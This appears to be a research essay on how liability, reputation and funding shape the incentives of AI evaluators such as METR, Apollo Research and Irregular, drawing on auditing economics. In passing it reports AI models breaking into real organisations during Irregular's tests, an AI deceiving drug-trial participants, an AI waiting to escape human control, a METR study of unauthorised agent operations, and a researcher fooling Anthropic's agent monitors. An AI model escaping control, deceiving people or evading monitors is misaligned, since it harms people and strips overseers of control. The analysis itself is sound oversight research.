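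A rich organisation that began evaluating AI models could put the work into a subsidiary with few assets. Victims could then recover little, although the parent's reputation might still suffer if both used the same name. So the size of an evaluator's parent doesn't reliably show how much the evaluator has at stake.

### British partners with protected savings

Dye's theory implies that audits should get worse when partners can protect their wealth. The UK provided a test in 2001, when it allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships (LLPs). British auditors had been able to limit their liability until a scandal in the late 1920s persuaded people that auditors needed their own money at risk.

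Lennox and Li compare ordinary partnerships with limited liability partnerships (LLPs) using the example of a firm that holds $50m and loses a lawsuit for $150m. In an ordinary partnership, the partners lose the $50m and up to $100m of their personal wealth, including the savings of partners who had nothing to do with the audit. In an LLP, the firm still loses its $50m, but only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk.

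The change gives partners less reason to check their colleagues' work, because a colleague's mistake can no longer cost them their savings. But they may take more care over their own audits, since avoiding negligence now guarantees that they keep those savings.

To see which effect was stronger, Lennox and Li studied 392,987 audits by 95 firms from 1999 to 2008. They compared changes at the 38 firms that became LLPs with changes over the same period at the 57 that kept unlimited liability. After becoming LLPs, firms were no less likely to give clients a critical audit opinion, and their clients' accruals showed no sign of weaker audits. The firms didn't lose market share or have to lower their fees. Investors in their clients showed no significant reaction either.

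Lennox and Li also did not find that partners had taken money out of their firms, which Dye's model predicts they would do. Among the 21 LLPs with suitable accounts, the average partner's stake in the firm rose at 13 and fell at 8 in the year after the change. But many firms didn't publish these figures, and some partners may have moved money earlier.

These results fit the view that partners were protecting the firm's reputation and the money they still had in it. They don't show that personal liability has no effect, because firms chose whether to become LLPs, and those that did tended to be larger and have riskier clients. Partners may also have thought a lawsuit was unlikely to exhaust the firm's assets, in which case protecting their personal savings would change their behaviour very little.

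After becoming LLPs, firms shifted towards publicly traded clients, whose auditors are more likely to be sued. This resembles Shavell's warning about risky activities. Lower personal risk apparently affected which audits the partners accepted more than how they carried them out. An evaluator with little to lose might likewise work to its usual standard but agree to assess models that a wealthier one would turn down.

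Lennox and Li contrast their findings with a study by Firth and colleagues, which found that Chinese partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely to issue critical opinions between 2000 and 2004 than audit firms with limited liability. The firms with limited liability were companies, which protected the savings of even a negligent partner. This may explain why the two studies differ, though another possible reason is China's weaker institutions.

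### Comparing reputation with damages

Large auditors have more future business and more wealth to lose, so it is hard to tell which makes them careful. Lennox's *Audit Quality and Auditor Size* (1999) tried to separate the two explanations by looking at lawsuits and what happened to auditors after public criticism. The findings supported fear of lawsuits more than fear of losing clients as the reason for their care.

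Reputation can still matter where lawsuits are rare. Japanese auditors faced almost no legal liability, but a study by Skinner and Srinivasan, cited by Rothenberg, found that ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, lost a quarter of its clients after an audit failure at the company Kanebo.

In laboratory markets, researchers can introduce each incentive separately. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran an experiment in which 936 participants traded credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn. Making sellers liable had a crucial effect on how well the market worked, while letting them build a reputation had little effect. Reputation may therefore be less effective in auditing than in markets where buyers soon discover what they have bought. Liability protected customers in the experiment from inadequate treatment, but it would offer less protection against a seller that could not pay.

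Penalties with the same average cost can affect behaviour differently. A 10% chance of losing $1m and a 0.1% chance of losing $100m both cost $100,000 on average. *How Auditor Legal Liability Influences the Detection and Frequency of Fraudulent Financial Reporting* summarises experiments by Burton and co-authors (2011) that compared penalties with equal average costs. Participants playing auditors put more effort into finding fraud when the rules excluded extreme penalties, and those playing clients committed less fraud. If real evaluators respond the same way, a small chance of ruin may motivate them even less than its average cost suggests. An evaluator worth $20m would have a further reason to discount the $100m penalty, because it could pay at most a fifth of it.

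Damages can even weaken the effect of reputation. In Rothenberg's model, an auditor that faces only a loss of reputation does costly extra work to avoid it. A negligence rule lets the auditor instead fall below the legal standard, save money on the audit, and risk paying damages. If the damages are low enough, it may do worse work than it would if it could not be sued. A later version, *Auditor Reputation Concerns, Legal Liability, and Standards* (2020), finds that this can happen when the legal standard is lax, while a strict standard makes reputation more effective. This seems relevant to an evaluator with few assets, because it will pay little in damages however much a court awards.

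Courts could instead place more of the liability on the company that hires the evaluator. In *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, Park and his colleagues studied American states where a change in a legal rule between 2000 and 2015 increased clients' legal risk relative to their auditors'. The clients then paid higher audit fees and had fewer restatements. The researchers infer that clients with more to lose demand better audits, although the clients may also have become more careful with their own accounts.

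An AI developer with $10bn at risk would save $50m on average if $1m of extra tests cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would have good reason to pay for those tests, even though its evaluator would not.

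## Reputation when the failure would end the market

A richer evaluator would take more care because it would have more to lose, but clients and donors can withdraw their support only if they are still there after the failure. If a missed danger ended AI development or killed everyone, no customers would be left to abandon the evaluator, however valuable it was. Economists have long studied a milder version of this problem, in which a seller knows that it is about to make its last sale.

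### Working backwards from the last sale

Suppose everyone knows that the firm in the earlier example, whose careful work costs 100 and careless work 60, will close in five years. In year five it has no later sales to protect, so it works carelessly and customers pay only 60. In year four it therefore has no year-five premium to lose, so it works carelessly then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium is large enough to prevent this. A firm that charged 500 in its last year would still save 40 by working carelessly.

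This reasoning from the end is called backward induction. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) illustrates it with Selten's story of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of 20 towns. The chain would like to start a price war with the first competitor to deter the other 19. But in the last town a price war would only lose money, so the chain won't fight there whatever it did before. Fighting in the 19th town therefore wouldn't deter the last competitor. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights. Economists call this the chainstore paradox because many people think real businesses behave differently.

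A retiring partner or owner is easier to deal with, since the firm can hold back some of his pay or he can sell the firm's name. Both remedies depend on business continuing after he leaves.

### An end that nobody can date

The argument works only if everyone can identify the last year. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) analyses agreements that no outsider enforces. Each side stops only if it would gain more by stopping now than the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. If the end is uncertain, continuing is always worth something, so a high enough premium can keep a seller honest.

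Let q be the chance that the market ends each year for reasons unrelated to the seller's work. A premium of m a year is then worth m × (1 − q) ÷ (r + q), because each future payment arrives only if the market has lasted that long. With certain detection, the firm works carefully if

m ≥ 40 × (r + q) ÷ (1 − q).

| Chance that the market ends each year | Premium needed at 10% interest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
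| 1% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 8.9 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 50% | 48 |

The premium rises steeply with q but stays finite as long as q is below 100%. If a seller cannot raise its price, a higher q reduces the bond. The evaluator with $15m of franchise value might expect to earn $1.5m a year indefinitely. If it comes to believe its market has a 10% chance of ending each year, the same income is worth only $6.75m. At 20%, it is worth $4m, which is too little to deter cheating that would gain it $1m and have a 20% chance of being detected. Evaluators who expect AI to cause a catastrophe soon, whatever they do, therefore have less reason to protect their reputations.

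Uncertain end dates don't always sustain reputation. Rasmusen distinguishes a constant chance of ending from an unknown date that must fall before a fixed deadline. If a funder might stop at any time but will certainly stop by 2035, everyone can reason backwards from that year. With a constant chance of ending, the expected time remaining is the same after ten years as it was at the start.

Even a fixed end does less damage if people are slightly unsure about it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that slightly relaxing the assumption that everyone knows the number of rounds, knows that the others know it, and so on, makes cooperation possible. Klein and Leffler add that customers may gain from buying even though they know that some sellers are secretly in their last year and will cheat.

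Rasmusen points out that if customers expect careless work, it remains a possible outcome however long the market lasts.

### Doubt about what kind of seller it is

Customers may also suspect that a seller is honest by nature, which gives a calculating seller a reason to behave honestly. Suppose customers value careful work at 200 and careless work at 60, and think there is a one-in-three chance that the firm is too scrupulous to cheat. In the firm's last year they will pay up to 107, since they see a one-in-three chance of careful work. If they find out that the firm cheated the year before, they will pay only 60. By working carefully in its second-to-last year, a calculating firm gives up 40 but earns an extra 47 the next year, which is worth 42 after discounting, so it works carefully until its last year and then cheats.

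In a long relationship, much less doubt is enough. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied two players who choose whether to cooperate in each of a known number of rounds. Suppose both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if neither does, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 1.5 and leaves the partner with −1. One player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

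A calculating player who cheats reveals that he is not playing tit-for-tat, and cooperation collapses. He therefore does better by copying tit-for-tat until near the end. Kreps and colleagues' formulas imply that, with these numbers, neither player cheats while more than 73 rounds remain, provided the players don't settle on an equilibrium when another would improve on it. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they would cooperate for at least the first 927. Kreps and colleagues describe the bound as loose, so cooperation may last longer. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

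Whether players cooperate depends on the kind of doubt they have about each other. In a second version, a few players enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. Cooperation then requires each side to suspect that the other might be such a person, and even that doesn't guarantee it. This requirement matters less in auditing, where customers have little to gain by cheating and only the seller's motives are in question.

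Rasmusen distinguishes a reputation for choosing to do good work from a reputation for being the kind of seller that would do it even if it weren't profitable. In ordinary years, outsiders can't tell a scrupulous evaluator from a calculating one that imitates it. The two evaluators would behave differently once imitation stopped being profitable, as it would with a failure that ended the market.

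### When the failure ends the market

An outside event that closes the market hurts careful and careless sellers alike, and a higher premium can make up for that risk. This doesn't work when the failure that should drive customers away from a seller also eliminates those customers.

Let s now stand for the chance that the market survives the failure. If poor work comes to light only through that failure, the condition for deterring it becomes

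d × s × B > G.

With a gain of $1m and a 20% chance of detection, the bond must exceed $5m if the market is sure to survive (s = 1), $50m if s is 10%, and $500m if s is 1%. If s is zero, the expected loss of the bond is also zero, so no bond of any size deters that failure.

The evaluator still loses its income when the market ends, whether or not it worked carefully, though carelessness may have made that outcome more likely. For the evaluator with $15m of franchise value, spending an extra $1m on testing to cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% protects $75,000 of its own income on average. That incentive comes from its interest in the market's survival, so it would remain even if nobody could trace the mistake.

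How much of the bond remains depends on what the failure destroys.

| What the failure destroys | Who is left to punish the evaluator | What the evaluator still has at stake |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Other developers, donors and courts | Nearly the whole bond |
| The legal market for the technology | Courts, employers and clients in other fields | Its savings and its other work |
| Social order | Survivors without working courts or markets | Almost nothing that customers provide |
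| Humanity | Nobody | Nothing |

When a scandal ruins one firm, the market usually survives. The market for audits outlived Arthur Andersen, and the remaining auditors could see what the scandal had done to the firm.

A ban lies in between. Suppose $12m of the evaluator's $15m comes from testing AI models and $3m from testing other software. A ban would destroy the $12m whether or not the evaluator had been careful, so customers could punish it only by taking away the other $3m. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $600,000, which is less than the $1m gain. But a government that banned some kinds of AI might hire evaluators to check that developers complied, and it would presumably avoid any that had missed the original danger. The more likely this seems, the higher s is.

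Lawsuits fail in similar ways. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil argues for making AI developers pay for the harm they cause. He observes that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts to sue in. Even if the courts survived, the deaths of a million people would bankrupt the company responsible, and victims could recover no more than its assets. During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, the developer Anthropic urged lawmakers to focus on deterrence by holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil broadly shared the preference for deterrence, but objected that Anthropic's chief executive had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and nobody could hold a company responsible after an extinction.

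A wealthier guarantor can cover some larger harms, but not a failure that would end the market. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and notes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. A government that can compensate the victims of a nuclear accident still cannot pay anyone after extinction.

Reputation also depends on people learning from past failures. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, presents Professor Wiener's argument that "underdeterrence" is one reason societies neglect rare catastrophes. In his view, the best reason to act in advance is that people can't learn about such catastrophes from experience, and he considers this a stronger reason than uncertainty.

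### Care that smaller failures reward

One reply is that an evaluator doesn't choose its level of care separately for each danger. Trained staff, accurate records and reliable test software help it catch small dangers as well as large ones, and customers will still be there to punish it for missing the small ones.

Suppose the $1m of extra testing also cuts the chance of a smaller public failure from 20% to 10%. For example, the evaluator might miss a flaw that lets criminals empty users' bank accounts. If such a failure would cost the evaluator its whole $15m bond, the testing saves it $1.5m on average and is worth doing. The testing also cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, even though s is zero for it.

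Now suppose the evaluator could spend the same $1m testing only for the flaws that cause public failures, cutting the chance of such a failure from 20% to 8%. This would save it $1.8m, so it would choose the narrower tests and leave the chance of the catastrophe at 1%. Its record would also look better than that of an evaluator that had divided its effort, so clients who judged by the record would reward it. The reply therefore works only where the two kinds of failure have the same causes, or where the evaluator can't easily direct its care at one of them.

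Some dangerous AI systems might cause no small failures. Weil describes a system that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Tests for everyday misbehaviour would miss the danger. An evaluator would need different and perhaps much more expensive tests, and its clients would have no bad experiences to prompt them to ask for these.

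### Punishing near misses

A near miss is a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects. The harm is limited, but it shows that the system will deceive people in ways its developers never intended. Donors and developers could then abandon the evaluator that approved the system, before a catastrophe happens.

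Whether this threat is strong enough depends on how common near misses are. Suppose the $1m of testing halves the chances of both a near miss and a catastrophe, and any near miss would cost the evaluator its whole $15m bond. The testing pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a near miss by at least 6.7 percentage points. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only half a point, so near misses would have to be about 13 times as common as catastrophes. If a near miss cost only a tenth of the bond, they would have to be about 133 times as common. Weil, who proposes extra damages after near misses, accepts that this approach also requires them to be much more common than catastrophes.

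A near miss can damage an evaluator's reputation only if outsiders recognise it as one. If the drug trial injures three people, clients may see a minor accident and change nothing. Trout doubts that anyone could easily identify the small harms that go with uninsurable risks. He makes this objection to Weil's damages, but it applies equally to reputation. Punishment also gives an evaluator a reason to keep quiet about near misses that only it has noticed. Others might learn more if an evaluator could report its near misses without losing support, but it would then have less to fear from causing them.

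### Fear of the catastrophe itself

People who test AI models would die in an extinction too, so even purely selfish ones have a reason to prevent it. This motive doesn't depend on detection or on the market's survival. At the earlier assumed value of $10m per life, halving a 1% chance of extinction would be worth $2.5m in total to an evaluator's 50 employees. That is more than the $1m cost of the testing, which the reputational bond gave them no reason to pay.

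The motive is weaker when one person decides. The director's own share of the benefit is $50,000, and she may happily spend $1m of a nonprofit's money to get it because the money isn't hers. But a developer could offer her a job worth an extra $1m to her in return for a clean report. If that report adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, avoiding the added risk to her own life is worth only $100,000 to her by the same measure. She would refuse only if affection for her family or concern for strangers made up the other $900,000.

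Fear also depends on what people believe. An evaluator who thinks a danger is a hundred times less likely than it is will fear it a hundred times less, and a large contract may make that belief convenient. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction risk that Weil mentions and kept developing AI. They may have thought they could do it more safely than others, or that stopping would change little if their competitors continued.

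An evaluator could reason the same way. If there is a 90% chance that the developer of a dangerous model will find another evaluator to approve it, refusing approval prevents only a tenth of the added risk. The director in the example would then value her refusal at $10,000 instead of $100,000.

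## What AI evaluation organisations have to lose

The hypothetical evaluator's $5m in the bank is close to METR's net assets, which were $5.4m at the end of 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The $15m of franchise value is harder to check, because METR sells almost nothing and has no profits to value.

### Who tests AI models and who pays

AI developers do most of the testing of their models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations evaluated models from several developers, and some had received money from a developer whose models they helped to evaluate. Their funding came largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and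 government sources, and was more concentrated than chance alone would produce. The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other links between them.

METR took in $13.6m in 2024 and spent $8.2m. Donations made up 99.7% of its income, and it earned nothing from services. Some of the money came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that had promised about $17m for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR has grown quickly since. It had about 30 staff in April 2026, and in the six months to August it announced another $71m in commitments, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

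METR takes no payment from AI developers, but it uses their models free of charge. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the free use as given in exchange for help with testing, which makes it look a little like payment in kind. The benefit goes beyond testing, since METR also uses the models for its own research and engineering. METR was once willing to accept gifts from developers' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding, but it now refuses them.

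Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users or developers, operated under a nonprofit sponsor until January 2026. It then became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The new company raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It is also building tools that monitor AI coding agents, and wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. A developer could therefore be buying Apollo's monitoring tools while Apollo is evaluating its models.

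To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will add a second mission director if the board grows to six. Either way, mission directors hold a third of the seats, so the other directors could outvote them if the board decides by simple majority.

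Irregular, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, is an ordinary commercial firm that tests whether AI models can find security flaws or carry out attacks. Its clients include the leading AI developers. Investors valued it at $450m when it raised $80m in September 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. A year later it had 50 employees and was seeking money at a valuation of $1.5bn, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, though the terms were not yet final.

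Some governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it has no investors to please or sales to lose. It is also one of METR's donors.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Main sources of money | Who could withdraw support |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Donors, or developers by ending access |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors, customers, some philanthropy | Investors and customers, or developers by ending access |
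| Irregular | Private company | Investors, AI developers, governments | Developers, as both clients and providers of access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of government | Taxes | Ministers, or developers by ending access |

### Why a budget is not a franchise value

If METR spent the $71m over two to three years, it would have $24m to $36m a year. Protos instead doubled the six-month figure to get $142m a year, but donors often commit money for several years at once, and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

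METR's franchise value is much smaller than the present value of its funding, because it has to spend the money on staff, computing and offices, and would avoid those costs by closing. Suppose it spends $30m a year and expects to keep raising that much. At an interest rate of 10%, the present value of that funding is $300m, but METR would be worth that much only if it received the money for doing nothing.

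That value may be close to zero in money terms. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and METR says it has to compete with those developers for staff. Many of its researchers could probably earn as much at a developer, or more if shares are included.

They may still prefer to work at METR because they value its independence or purpose. If it has 50 staff who cost $400,000 each, and having to leave would be as bad for the average employee as a 15% pay cut, the loss is $60,000 a year per person, or $3m a year in total. With interest at 10% and a 10% chance each year that the funding ends for unrelated reasons, the present value of that loss is 4.5 times the annual amount, or $13.5m.

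| Average loss from having to leave | Yearly quasi-rent | Franchise value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 5% of pay | $1m | $4.5m |
| 15% of pay | $3m | $13.5m |
| 30% of pay | $6m | $27m |

All these numbers are rough guesses, but even the highest franchise value is less than a tenth of $300m. Outsiders would have trouble making better estimates, whereas the customers in Klein and Leffler's model know how much a seller has to lose. Under its policy *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information, including details of its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality, and only the lowest level is public.

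The reputational bond could be smaller than the franchise value. If donors have already committed two years of funding and honour those commitments after a scandal, the losses start in the third year and have a present value of about $9m. At a 20% chance of detection, a $9m bond deters only misconduct that gains less than $1.8m. The bond would be smaller still if the same donors would fund the same people under a new name.

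A commercial firm's market price is closer to a franchise value, since it reflects expected profits after costs. At $1.5bn, Irregular would be worth $30m per employee, compared with $270,000 for METR in the middle estimate. But investors are presumably paying for products and growth that Irregular doesn't have yet, and the price also includes its cash. The price doesn't measure the bond either, because an evaluator with a huge franchise value has very little at stake if its clients would stay after a failure. The valuation under discussion was more than three times the previous one, even though AI models had reached the internet during tests that Irregular hosted.

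### What a scandal would take away

Access to AI companies' internal models and information may matter more to METR than money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study from early 2026 that assessed whether AI agents inside the companies that built them could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for the study and gave it non-public information about how the companies used them. Donors can't buy that kind of access. Without it, METR could still test public models, but its assessments would be less useful to governments and to the donors who pay for them.

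Developers might end access over a leak as readily as over a mistaken finding. METR therefore tells only the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by a codename, which unreleased model they are testing. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that fears losing access has a strong reason to guard developers' secrets, but that fear doesn't necessarily make its findings more accurate.

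METR could also lose its influence. It is best known for a chart that tracks the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. Investors follow the chart closely, and AI companies have tried to beat one another's scores on it. If people stopped trusting METR's measurements, it might keep its budget for a while but lose the attention that makes its work worthwhile.

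If METR closed, its staff would keep their skills, and most could find well-paid work at the companies they had been evaluating. They have no claim on METR's reserves to lose, since an American charity that closes must pass its remaining assets to other charitable purposes. The audit partner who earned £200,000 more than he could elsewhere had much more of his own money at stake.

### Why a nonprofit may gain less from cheating

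A weak bond matters less if the people in charge have little to gain. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, made this case in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A person who pays a relief organisation to feed people overseas never sees whether the food arrives. If the organisation were a business, its owner could deliver less food and keep the difference. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but cannot legally distribute it to the people who control the organisation, so they have less reason to cut corners. METR's donors similarly pay for assessments that they mostly cannot check.

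The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modelled this idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). An entrepreneur agrees a price with a customer and then chooses a quality that no court can verify. If she owns a business, she keeps every dollar she saves by doing worse work. If she runs a nonprofit, she can spend the savings only on perks, such as a nicer office or a lighter workload, and a dollar of perks is worth less to her than a dollar of cash. In both cases, she dislikes letting the customer down.

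Suppose an evaluator could save $1m by skipping tests it promised to run, and skipping them would bother its director as much as losing $400,000. If she owned the evaluator as a business, she would gain the $1m, so she would skip the tests. If she ran it as a nonprofit, she would have to take the savings as perks. If a dollar of perks is worth 30 cents to her, the savings would be worth only $300,000, so she would run the tests. Customers who understand this will pay a nonprofit more. In the model, an entrepreneur chooses the nonprofit form if the higher price makes up for having to take her profit in perks.

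But a nonprofit's director does not necessarily need a smaller bond. If exposure would cost her organisation future surpluses, she values those at 30 cents on the dollar too, so the discount applies to both sides of the condition d × B > G and cancels out. The nonprofit form helps only if she stands to lose something she values in full, such as her job or her self-respect.

METR's estimated franchise value is the personal loss its staff would suffer if they had to leave. With a franchise value of $13.5m and a 20% chance of detection, their expected loss from skipping tests is $2.7m. If they decided together and valued perks bought with the savings at 30 cents on the dollar, they would skip tests only if doing so saved more than $9m. That is nearly a third of the assumed annual budget, so a small bond may well be enough to prevent ordinary skimping.

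The argument is weaker if a nonprofit can turn its savings into higher pay. Hansmann recognised that managers could take some of the surplus this way. Managers may find this easier at an AI evaluator than at most charities, because they can justify almost any salary by pointing to what AI developers offer. Apollo's change of form also weakens the protection, since its shareholders can benefit directly from money it saves. Its mission directors are meant to offset this, but they can object to poor work only if they notice it.

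### Rewards that nonprofit status leaves in place

Hansmann's argument is about money, but an evaluator's staff can enjoy privileged access, praise from donors, public attention or better career prospects even if the organisation distributes no surplus.

Access may be the most tempting of these rewards because developers control it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced the next month. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them.

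SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got more limited access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after SecureBio had finished reviewing part of a company risk report. This gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy, though there is no sign that it has influenced the review. Even METR's stronger rights protect only the reports it is allowed to work on, since developers still choose their evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and notes that some also demand results very quickly.

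DeAngelo's arithmetic illustrates the pressure on an evaluator to soften its reports. Suppose four developers are equally valuable to an evaluator, and one threatens to end its access over an unfavourable report. The evaluator will refuse to soften the report only if the probability of exposure, multiplied by the share of the other three developers that would then end its access, is above one third. The others might not do so, since some may prefer an evaluator known to be lenient. In that case, any punishment would have to come from donors and governments.

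Donors who know the subject can do this well, because they can ask to see an evaluator's records and needn't wait for thousands of customers to notice a problem. But an evaluator with one main funder has a strong reason to reach conclusions that the funder likes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, has received about $48m since 2022 from a single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, according to the grants listed in its *Support us*. Nearly half of that came in one grant in October 2026. METR has a wider range of donors, so it risks less by disappointing one of them.

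It isn't obvious which conclusions donors prefer. People who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe may find an alarming report more convincing than a reassuring one. A donor who owns shares in a developer would lose money if an alarming report lowered the share price. Protos reported an allegation, which it had not verified, that Anthropic shares help to fund foundations that support METR. METR's list of supporters, which is incomplete, does not name these foundations.

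Striking results probably get more public attention. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they can also benefit developers, because evidence that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. A developer can promote such findings by choosing what goes in its system cards and who gets access. An evaluator that overstates a model's abilities might therefore please its donors, the press and the developer.

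Career prospects affect individuals more than organisations. In the middle estimate above, each METR employee's share of the franchise value is $270,000, so a 20% chance of exposure costs her $54,000 on average. If a milder report would raise her chance of getting a job at the developer by ten percentage points, and the job is worth an extra $1m to her, she gains $100,000 on average from writing it, more than her expected loss.

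But it isn't clear that developers prefer to hire lenient evaluators. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled some of the software that monitors its AI agents. Most security teams would want to hire someone who could do that. A finding that delays a profitable model might be less welcome, even if it took as much skill. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), evaluators tried to limit some of these conflicts in 2025 by proposing minimum conditions covering access to models, pay that depends on outcomes, and when evaluators should withdraw from an assessment.

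### False reassurance and false alarm

An evaluator can give false reassurance by missing a real danger, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that doesn't exist. METR risked both errors in its study of AI agents inside companies. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised operation, which would be a false alarm if they lacked either. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, which would be false reassurance if they could.

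False reassurance seems to hurt an auditor's reputation more than a false alarm does. Clients and banks in the studies of audit partners reacted when a partner failed to warn of a collapse, but not when a partner gave a needless warning. Donors who worry about AI might judge evaluators the same way. Developers have the opposite interest, because a false alarm can delay a product, while false reassurance lets them release it.

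The two errors also differ in how likely they are to be discovered. False reassurance can go unnoticed for years if nobody uses the dangerous capability. A developer harmed by a false alarm will look for the mistake immediately, and it has better data than anyone else. Suppose an evaluator has a franchise value of $13.5m and faces the following odds.

| | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
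| Chance of exposure | 5% | 50% |
| Share of franchise value lost if exposed | 80% | 10% |
| Expected loss | $540,000 | $675,000 |

On these invented figures, an unsure evaluator has slightly more reason to reassure than to warn, even though an exposed false reassurance would cost it eight times as much as an exposed false alarm. If donors were more forgiving and an exposed false alarm cost only 2% of the franchise value, the expected loss from warning would fall to $135,000, and the evaluator would do better to warn.

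A firm that depends on developers for both fees and access probably has more to lose from a false alarm than from a missed danger. An evaluator funded by donations has less to lose from false alarms, unless developers respond by ending its access. A government institute might be harshly criticised for failing to warn of a disaster, but ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may object to needless warnings. None of these incentives depends on how much harm each error would do to everyone else.

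Some false alarms are never exposed, because it is difficult to disprove a warning that something may soon become possible. They can still do damage if they are frequent. Leicht worries that people will gradually get used to alarming results, and that evaluators will be suspected of working with developers. An evaluator that exaggerates bears only part of this harm, and the rest falls on more careful evaluators, as it does on partners who share a name in an audit firm.

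An evaluator that fears both errors can protect itself by adding so many qualifications that no later event could prove it wrong. Its findings are then of little use to anyone deciding whether to release a model. METR says its broad access to the four companies let it state its conclusions about risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Better access can therefore make an evaluator's mistakes easier to identify, but it also gives the evaluator more to lose if developers withdraw that access.

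## What followed when AI evaluations proved faulty

The estimate of METR's franchise value is a guess, because its donors and the developers it works with have never abandoned it. But since 2025 several AI evaluators have admitted serious mistakes or had them exposed by critics. How much they lost afterwards gives some idea of how strong a reputational bond is in practice.

Clients and donors have good reason to punish negligence and bias more than honest errors, because negligence and bias are likely to continue, while an honest error is a poor guide to an evaluator's next piece of work. An honest error is one that reasonable care would not have prevented. A negligent evaluator skips a precaution that was worth the effort, and a biased one leans towards results that please a funder or client, or that attract attention.

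### Irregular's tests

In Irregular's tests, AI models try to break into made-up companies inside a closed computer environment. During some tests in 2026, the environment had a working internet connection, although the models were told it did not. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then broke into the systems of real organisations. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic reported three such organisations and Google confirmed three. One of the made-up companies happened to share its name with a real website, which several models attacked, so the developers' counts may overlap.

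In July OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in by its own models, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs and find the fault. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company had noticed the open connection, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Only six of the runs involved a break-in, so someone who checked 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

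Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published its findings three days later. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own case on 4 August, after hearing from Irregular. Meta disclosed its case the next day, and the blogger Willison quotes its spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google did not confirm its case until September, though Irregular says it told the developers involved in late July.

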